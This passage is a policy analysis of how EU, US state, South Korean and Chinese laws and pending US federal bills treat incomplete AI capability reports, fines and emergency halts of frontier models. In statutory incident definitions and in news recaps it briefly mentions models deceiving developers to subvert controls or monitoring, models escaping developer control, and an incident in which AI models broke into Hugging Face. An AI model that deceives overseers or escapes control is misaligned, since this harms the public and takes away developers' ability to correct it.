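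The words about incomplete information appear in the same clause as the power to punish a failure to answer a request, so they most naturally cover only answers to requests. On that reading, a provider that left out of its Model Report a test nobody had asked about could be fined only if the omission broke another duty under the Act. That would be harder to prove, since the Act doesn't list the tests a provider must run. The Commission can avoid the problem by asking for the test first and penalising an incomplete answer.

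A provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The response must be complete and no longer than 50 pages. Handing over the missing test at this stage may reduce the fine, but nothing in the rules cancels the original infringement. The only real right to fix a deficient submission covers technical faults, such as an unreadable file or an invalid electronic signature.

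The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete information. These rules make it risky for a provider to count on officials losing interest, but a fine imposed years after launch does little to limit harm in the meantime. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

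**Measures against the model.** *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

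A gap in the technical documentation is enough for the Commission to order compliance, the mildest of these measures. To order risk reduction, the Commission must first have run an evaluation and found cause for concern. The requirements for restriction or withdrawal are less clear. Read literally, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so a stubborn refusal to supply information might suffice. But the Commission must also act proportionately, under a general principle of EU law, and Mondaq's briefing describes restriction as a response to "serious cases". A court would probably overturn the withdrawal of a widely used model over one missing test if an evaluation could have supplied the result.

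The order to comply, the article's mildest measure, mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties to test for and assess systemic risks. If a provider had never assessed its model's ability to help make biological weapons, the Commission could fine it or evaluate the model, but it is unclear whether the Commission could order the provider to comply.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act (a prima facie infringement) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A disclosure gap could count as the breach, but showing urgency requires evidence of danger. In the invented case, a whistleblower's account of what the model did in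 the omitted test might be enough. This power is the closest EU law comes to a pause over an incomplete report. It may be open to challenge, because none of the four articles mentions interim measures and a provider could argue that an implementing regulation can't create them.

### "Simple" requests for AI systems

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act and gave the Commission direct supervision of certain AI systems, as distinct from the models they run on. These systems include applications built by the same company as the underlying model and AI features in very large online platforms.

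For these systems, the AI Office can send either a "simple" request, which nobody is obliged to answer, or one backed by a formal decision. According to Mondaq's briefing, a company that answers a simple request can be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading, but it can be fined merely for an incomplete reply only if the request came by decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction, so an incomplete answer about a model can lead to a fine.

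The law has good reason to treat voluntary answers more gently. If a company could be fined for a partial answer but not for silence, its lawyers would advise silence. But a partial answer can also mislead. If a company says it "tested the system and found no serious risk" but leaves out a test that found one, its answer is incomplete, and the Commission could probably call it misleading too.

Draft procedural rules don't change this. They cover companies' access to the evidence against them, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission consulted on the draft from 12 October to 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

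### California, New York and Illinois

The three US state laws share much of their wording, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks their sponsors coordinated them deliberately. California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the changes brought the act closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to the National Law Review.

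All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They place most of their duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

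#### What makes a report deficient

The penalty clauses don't use the word "incomplete". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes similar grounds, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds failure to obtain the yearly audit it requires.

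Whether a document complies depends largely on what the developer has promised. The transparency report has to summarise the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. Suppose the framework in the invented case promised a biological weapons test. The developer would have to report the test's result, even if it was inconclusive. If the developer never ran the test, the report might be accurate, but the developer would have broken its framework. If the framework never mentioned such a test, the developer could probably leave it out, as long as the omission didn't make the rest of the report misleading.

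This arrangement spares legislators from choosing tests that would soon become outdated, but it rewards developers that promise little. Only New York's wording does much to counter this. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" it. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

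A prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent or negligence when a document is missing. A false statement, however, has to be materially false or misleading, and all three laws exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would have a strong defence if it honestly called an ambiguous test inconclusive, but not if it used the word to hide a clear and worrying result.

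Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The laws don't require them to send the full text to the state automatically, so a regulator may know that something is missing but be unable to judge whether it matters.

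Illinois partly solves this problem. From 2028 it requires an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year, with access to all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report and explain any material deviation from the rules. But the state receives a redacted version of the audit, and an adverse finding doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The audit checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and that framework may be undemanding.

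#### What counts as a critical safety incident

The states also require reports when something goes wrong. All three define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, as any of four events:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone is killed or hurt as a result;
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a "loss of control" over a model that kills or injures someone;
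4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

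The definition leaves out many events that a safety regulator would want to know about. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has no incident to report. A dangerous result in a laboratory test isn't an incident either. A hack such as July's breach at Hugging Face would qualify only if it caused enough harm or involved a kind of deception the definition covers. By contrast, the EU's code asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

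The narrowness was partly a legislative compromise. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. They also added the good-faith exemption, made assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

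The deadlines differ more than the definition does. California gives a developer 15 days after "discovering" an incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, starting no later than when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. A developer in California might therefore delay the deadline by investigating slowly, but one in New York or Illinois must report a well-founded suspicion. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may amend an incident report when they learn more, which makes it easier to file an early, incomplete one, but the laws don't require them to amend it.

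#### Penalties, and something close to a pause

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the main penalty clauses. California's SB 53 imposes a civil penalty (Governor of California, 2025), with a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. None of the laws gives a developer a cure period before these penalties apply, although an attorney general can choose to send a letter first.

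These fines are small compared with what a developer could gain by withholding a result. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, a $3 million fine deters a developer only if it would gain less than $600,000. Even if detection were certain, a first offender would pay no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, because the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. Prosecutors might treat each missing document as a separate violation, but they would need a great many violations to match the maximum fine in the EU. Any improvement in reporting under the state laws will probably come more from publicity and the fear of later lawsuits than from the fines.

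New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. An incomplete capability report does not trigger this ban, because the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. After notice and a hearing, the regulator can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that operates without a statement, or $365,000 for a full year.

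The clause could become more important. In both states the statement must contain "all the information required" by the regulator, and New York's office can also write rules that call for additional reporting. It might try to require confirmation that a developer has completed its risk assessments. A developer without that confirmation would then have no legal right to operate its model in New York. The courts might reject such a broad reading, and the act still gives the office no express power to shut a model down. But New York already has the basic structure of a rule triggered by missing information, although it requires very little information so far.

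#### The California bills of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two more bills on checking AI models. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither appears to change which reports are deficient under SB 53 or the penalty for them. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists SB 813 as an addition to the Government Code, while SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code.

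They could still affect how the state detects gaps. According to a separate California State Assembly analysis, the audits covered by an earlier version of SB 813 included checks of whether a model complies with state law. A developer could use such an audit to show that its reports are complete. But SB 53 still doesn't require one, so a developer is less likely to ask for an audit the more it has to hide.

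Other states may adopt the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. If this trend continues, more laws will penalise developers for breaking promises they wrote themselves.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers developers of the largest AI systems, defined by decree as those at or above 10^26 operations. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a violation, Article 40 lets it demand documents, send officials to investigate and order the developer to stop or correct the violation.

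Under Article 43, a developer that fails to submit a safety report can be fined only if it then disobeys the ministry's order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. In effect, the developer has as long as the order allows to correct the violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order to "stop" a violation might conceivably halt a system whose developer refused to assess it, but the obvious way to correct a missing report is to file it.

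China ties market access to paperwork much more tightly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counts ordinary chatbots among these services. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

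Article 21 of the measures has officials punish violations under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, where those laws set a penalty. Where they don't, officials can issue a warning and set a deadline for correction, then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Separate 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let officials revoke a filing that a company obtained by concealing facts or submitting false material, and in serious cases impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). For a company running a commercial chatbot, losing the filing would matter far more than the fine.

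In August 2023, shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that they lacked the necessary permits. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs. The campaign's targets included unregistered services, but the total also covered products for cloning voices and making fake nude images, so it doesn't show how many lost access only because of a missing filing.

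The Chinese rules show that a government can make reporting a condition of staying on the market and enforce it on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that this would work for reports on dangerous capabilities. The filing process mainly tests whether a service produces forbidden content, which officials can check by typing in questions. Checking whether a developer has thoroughly tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons takes much more expertise. A small unregistered app is also far easier to remove than a leading model that many businesses use.

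### The laws compared

| Law | What counts as deficient | State of mind | Cure period | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Pause over a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers; refused access; breach of the Act's duties | Intent or negligence | None in the Act; up to 15 business days for late reports under the code | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possibly; an interim block also needs an urgent risk |
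| California SB 53 | Missing or non-compliant document; false statement; unreported incident; broken framework | None for documents; good-faith exception for statements | None | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No express power |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus no company disclosure statement | As in California | None | Attorney general; state AI office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Only a missing company statement makes operation unlawful |
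| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in New York, plus no yearly audit | As in California | None | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | As in New York | As in New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Safety results not submitted | None stated | In effect, the time allowed by a correction order | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, for ignoring the order | Unclear; the ministry can order a violation to stop |
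| China's filing rules | Missing filing; concealed facts or false material | None stated for a missing filing | Usually a deadline to correct | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | 100,000 yuan for a dishonest algorithm filing; other laws may allow more | Yes, by suspending the service |

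## Bills that would halt a model, and who must prove what

Two bills in the US Congress would let the federal government stop a model, but under nearly opposite conditions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar a developer from releasing a model while the developer withheld information that officials had requested. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow an emergency halt only after the government decided that the model was dangerous. The choice of condition determines which side bears the burden of proof when the facts are disputed, and therefore which side loses if neither can prove its case.

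Neither bill has become law. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

### A ban on release for missing information

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 4 would require developers to take part and to supply, on request, the materials "necessary to carry out the program". These may include the code, training data, model weights and details of the training. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation,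 with no maximum.

Officials wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that the missing material could have changed any decision. The bill gives developers no hearing and no time to correct a violation, and it doesn't name an official or court to decide whether they have complied. The halt would be nearly automatic, but someone would still have to judge what was "necessary".

The test results would have no effect on release. A developer that took part and answered every request could lawfully release a model that had failed every test. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found and, within 360 days, send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight. The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for later legislation, and the ban is meant to make developers keep supplying it.

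"Deploy" means giving people outside the company access, so the ban doesn't cover training or internal use. The daily fine for withholding information applies even if the developer releases nothing. The ban applies to the developer rather than to a particular model, so a company that held back records about one model might be unable to release another. Because the duty to supply information arises on request, an omission wouldn't breach it until an official asked for the missing item.

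An untested capability wouldn't be a violation either, but the department could use the weights to run the test itself. A reporting duty does less to address the developer's incentive not to test.

The only penalty for breaking the ban is the same daily fine. At the minimum rate, the fines on a developer that stood to gain $200 million by withholding a result would take 200 days to reach that amount. Courts could set a higher rate, and few large companies would openly defy a federal statute. But the bill does not expressly authorize anyone to take a model offline.

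### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act grew out of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft relied on audits, reports and fines of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, just after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that includes a power to stop a model. It would also displace the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep.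 Trahan's office.

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and the word describes the risk rather than the harm. Read literally, that might cover any model that carries such a risk today. A developer's lawyers would answer that "imminent" must narrow which catastrophic risks count, or the word would be redundant.

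An order would go through these steps:

1. **Notice.** The Secretary tells the developer about the concern and gives it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can explain why in writing, act at once and offer the chance to fix it promptly afterwards.
2. **Provisional order.** This requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, without a technical assessment. It takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
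3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The order then ends seven days after the decision, if the 45 days haven't already run out.
4. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days.
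5. **Renewal.** The Secretary can extend the order by up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.
6. **Court review.** A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the order normally stays in force meanwhile.

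Suppose the Secretary halted a model on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing ten days later. The decision might come as late as 10 April, and the provisional order would expire on 15 April. A final order issued that day would last until mid-July. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the halt during the first 45 days.

Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

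Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June 2026, the export-licence letter that led Anthropic to cut off Mythos and Fable might have been unenforceable. The government could still have argued that it acted on other national security grounds.

### What a reporting gap can do under the FRONTIER Act

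A missing or incomplete report isn't a ground for an emergency order. It can lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day again counting as a separate violation, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction "ensuring compliance". Because the bill requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or at the release of a model, a judge might order the developer to withdraw the model until it publishes the report. A judge would more likely just order the developer to publish it.

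The reporting duties are stronger than those in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to make weak commitments. Developers would have to send officials an unredacted copy of anything they redacted for the public. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

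But the bill gives officials little power to investigate. They could not issue subpoenas and would have no general right to examine a model or question staff. Most of their access would come through independent verification organisations, private assessors that the Under Secretary would license. Only "very large" developers must hire one, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier has access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and must report at least every six months. Officials can demand its full report and supporting materials, and can order an extra assessment at any time.

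If a verifier determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consider an emergency order but doesn't have to issue one. A refusal to give the verifier access has weaker consequences. The verifier describes the limits on its access in its report and may refer the violation to prosecutors, who can seek a fine. It must send the case to the Secretary only if it has also found such a risk, which it may be unable to do without the records.

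Smaller developers need no verifier. The Secretary could halt their models too, but would have to build a case from the developer's own reports, a whistleblower or another agency, so a developer that reveals less is harder to stop.

### Other proposals

Several other plans put more of the burden on developers. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September would require federal approval before the release of any advanced model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Development of the most powerful systems would stop until a new department had staff and rules. Silence would never help a developer, because it could not release an advanced model without approval.

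Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported on Senate talks about a middle course. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, covered in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for independent audits before release and access for qualified testers.

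The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the FRONTIER Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the two departments might dispute which could act.

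Some senators would rely on disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September, according to *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026). Schatz has argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

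#### Reviews with a deadline

In July, Warner had already proposed testing models before release, in a package described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), his bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. Developers who didn't would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. On that description, a developer that supplied the model could release it after 21 days even if the agency hadn't finished testing it.

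If a review lapses in this way, officials can't block a model by doing nothing, but developers have a reason to submit incomplete material and let the time run out. US merger law addresses this problem by starting the waiting period for a large merger, usually 30 days, only once the companies' notification to the government is complete. A request for more information extends the period until they have substantially complied. Under a similar rule for AI, a missing test would delay a release without anyone having to prove danger, and a slow evaluator couldn't delay it indefinitely.

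The text Warner filed in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a covered model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. A definition based on capability fits the purpose better than one based on computing power, but a developer that had run no tests could claim not to know that the law applied to it.

#### Amodei's plan

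Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in a 12 September essay for slower development of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

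A jump in capability would trigger the waiting period, even without a disclosure gap or a finding of danger, and evaluators could use the time to look for problems. However, someone would have to decide whether the new model was "much stronger", and a developer that ended its tests early might make a large jump look small. Proof is harder for a power to block training, because the government would have to act on predictions about a model that didn't yet exist. Evaluators inside the company would help with both problems, since they could read the test records without a formal request.

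### Who has to prove what

A developer and an official can read the same documents and still disagree about what a model can do. The law therefore needs a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and a standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence has to be.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives puts the burden of proof at the hearing on the Secretary but doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief that a contractor did something wrong, and an agency can temporarily suspend a contractor on that basis. To exclude the contractor for longer, the agency usually needs to show that the wrongdoing more likely than not occurred. If courts read "adequate evidence" in the bill as the contracting rules do, the Secretary's burden would be fairly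 light. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would also judge the Secretary's own order.

What officials have to prove probably matters more than the standard of proof. In the earlier illustration, a gap in a report followed by an alarm in a second test left a 35.5 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. An official who had to show that the model was probably dangerous would lose on that evidence, but one who only had to show a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe would have a good case.

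The Risk Evaluation Act doesn't assign a burden of proof. In a suit to collect the fine, the government would normally have to prove the violation, but it would only have to show that it had asked for something the programme needed and hadn't received it. Whether the model was dangerous wouldn't be at issue. Uncertainty about the danger would work against the developer, because it couldn't lawfully release the model in the meantime.

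#### Drawing conclusions from silence

Neither bill mentions adverse inference, which the Commerce Department already uses in trade cases. When a foreign company accused of selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices does not do its best to comply with a request for information, the department may rely on those available facts that count against the company. Ordinary civil courts are stricter when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept. A judge can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

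Under section 8, a refusal might help support a provisional order, particularly if the model was already strong at biology and the developer had turned down an offer to show the records in confidence. A refusal alone would be weak support for a final order, because a court would want some link between the missing record and a present danger to many people.

A workable rule might allow the inference only after the developer has received a specific request and a chance to answer confidentially, and only to justify temporary measures. A developer whose test really was inconclusive could then settle the matter by showing its records. The rule would give less protection to a developer that never kept proper records.

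#### Temporary halts

A temporary halt is easier to justify when the developer can end it quickly. If the missing item is an existing test record, the developer can produce it in a day. If nobody ran the test, the halt has to last as long as the test does, and a biological weapons evaluation with human participants could take weeks. The Risk Evaluation Act's ban would end as soon as the developer complied. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would end once the developer met its conditions, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

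Neither bill compensates a developer for a halt that turns out to be mistaken. In a private lawsuit, a party that obtains a preliminary injunction normally must put up money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrong. Federal court rules exempt the government from this, so officials have less reason than a private party to worry about the cost of an error.

#### Trade secrets

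The Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a model's weights, which are probably a developer's most valuable secret. The bill provides for classified testing but has no specific rules for storing or protecting the weights. The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards. Developers can redact their public reports, and the verifiers' reports and supporting materials are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

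Industry groups objected to the June draft. ArcaMax quoted Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who supported the effort in general but warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. A company that submits data knowing how the government may use them has a much weaker claim. A developer therefore has less reason to refuse to submit a test record if the law states in advance who will see it and for what purpose.

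#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, but much more suspicious of rules that force it to express opinions.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to take positions on contested subjects. California later gave up those provisions in a settlement. Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a duty to assess in writing the risk that online services would expose children to harmful material. That duty is more like capability reporting, since it would have made companies give opinions about the dangers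 of their own products.

AI developers have started to use these arguments. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

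Whether a model gave correct instructions for growing a pathogen is a matter of fact, unlike the definition of hate speech. A duty to report the score, the tools and the length of the test should be easier to defend than a duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Requiring existing records is safer still, because regulators and courts routinely do so. The Risk Evaluation Act mostly requires materials a developer already has, so it seems more open to property claims than to speech claims. The FRONTIER Act's public reports are more open to a speech challenge. If courts struck down those reporting duties, the emergency power could survive because it doesn't depend on them, but a ban triggered by an incomplete report could not.

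### One omission under both bills

The hypothetical developer says it left a biological weapons test out of its report because the result was inconclusive. A week before launch, an official suspects that the model did well on the test.

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would ask the developer for the test records. The developer might refuse, arguing that an inconclusive test wasn't "necessary" to the programme. If it then launched the model and a court sided with the department 100 days later, it would owe at least $100 million. Postponing the launch until the ruling would avoid that risk, but the developer would lose 100 days without compensation even if it won. Most developers would hand over the records, which is presumably the bill's purpose.

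Under the FRONTIER Act, the omission would break the law if the test was part of the developer's own safety framework. The Attorney General could sue, but the launch would probably go ahead. If the developer was large enough to have a verifier, the verifier could ask for the records, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. The bill sets no deadline for that assessment, so it might well come after the launch. An emergency order would require some other evidence of danger.

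| What happens next | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to supply the records | Release is unlawful; at least $1 million a day | Release can go ahead; a fine is possible |
| The records show an honestly inconclusive test | Release is lawful | Release is lawful; a fine for the omission is possible |
| The records show clear danger | Release is still lawful | The Secretary can halt the model |
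| The developer never ran the test | No violation, but the government can test the model itself | A fine if the framework promised the test; officials can order an assessment of a very large developer |

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the government would get the developer's records but couldn't stop a release if they were alarming. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could stop the release but might never get the records. A law could combine the two approaches by delaying release until the developer supplied the records and requiring a finding of danger for any longer halt. The government would also need a short time limit, or officials could prolong the delay by repeatedly asking for more documents.

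### The arguments over early powers

Supporters of powers to intervene early say the incidents of summer 2026 have already shown that they are needed. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and pressed for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In an open letter to senators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute in asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups complained that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If so, intervention may come too late under a law that requires proof of danger first.

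President Trump has replied that existing powers are adequate, according to Reuters, and has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The halt to Mythos and Fable partly supports his first claim, since the government stopped them without a new law. But it used export controls, which Congress wrote for another purpose. House Speaker Mike Johnson objects that heavy rules would "smother American innovation". This objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar approval system than against an emergency power that officials may seldom use.

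David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that leading companies will support rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. The Risk Evaluation Act is open to this criticism because its minimum fine of $1 million a day is the same for every developer above the computing threshold, and could ruin a start-up while barely affecting a large company. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies and lets officials raise its size thresholds but not lower them. A different weakness of that bill is that the verifiers would depend for their income on the developers they assess, though it tries to limit this problem with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on the verifiers' independence. Trump's complaint about the companies' proposals was that strong regulation would bankrupt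 them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would profit from it.

Critics also point to the risk of error, as Anthropic did over the June halt. A ban triggered by missing information makes such errors more likely, since most models with gaps in their reports may be harmless. Defenders can reply that a mistaken ban does little harm if the developer can end it by sending a file. That reply fails when the developer and officials disagree about whether the file exists or whether officials are entitled to it.

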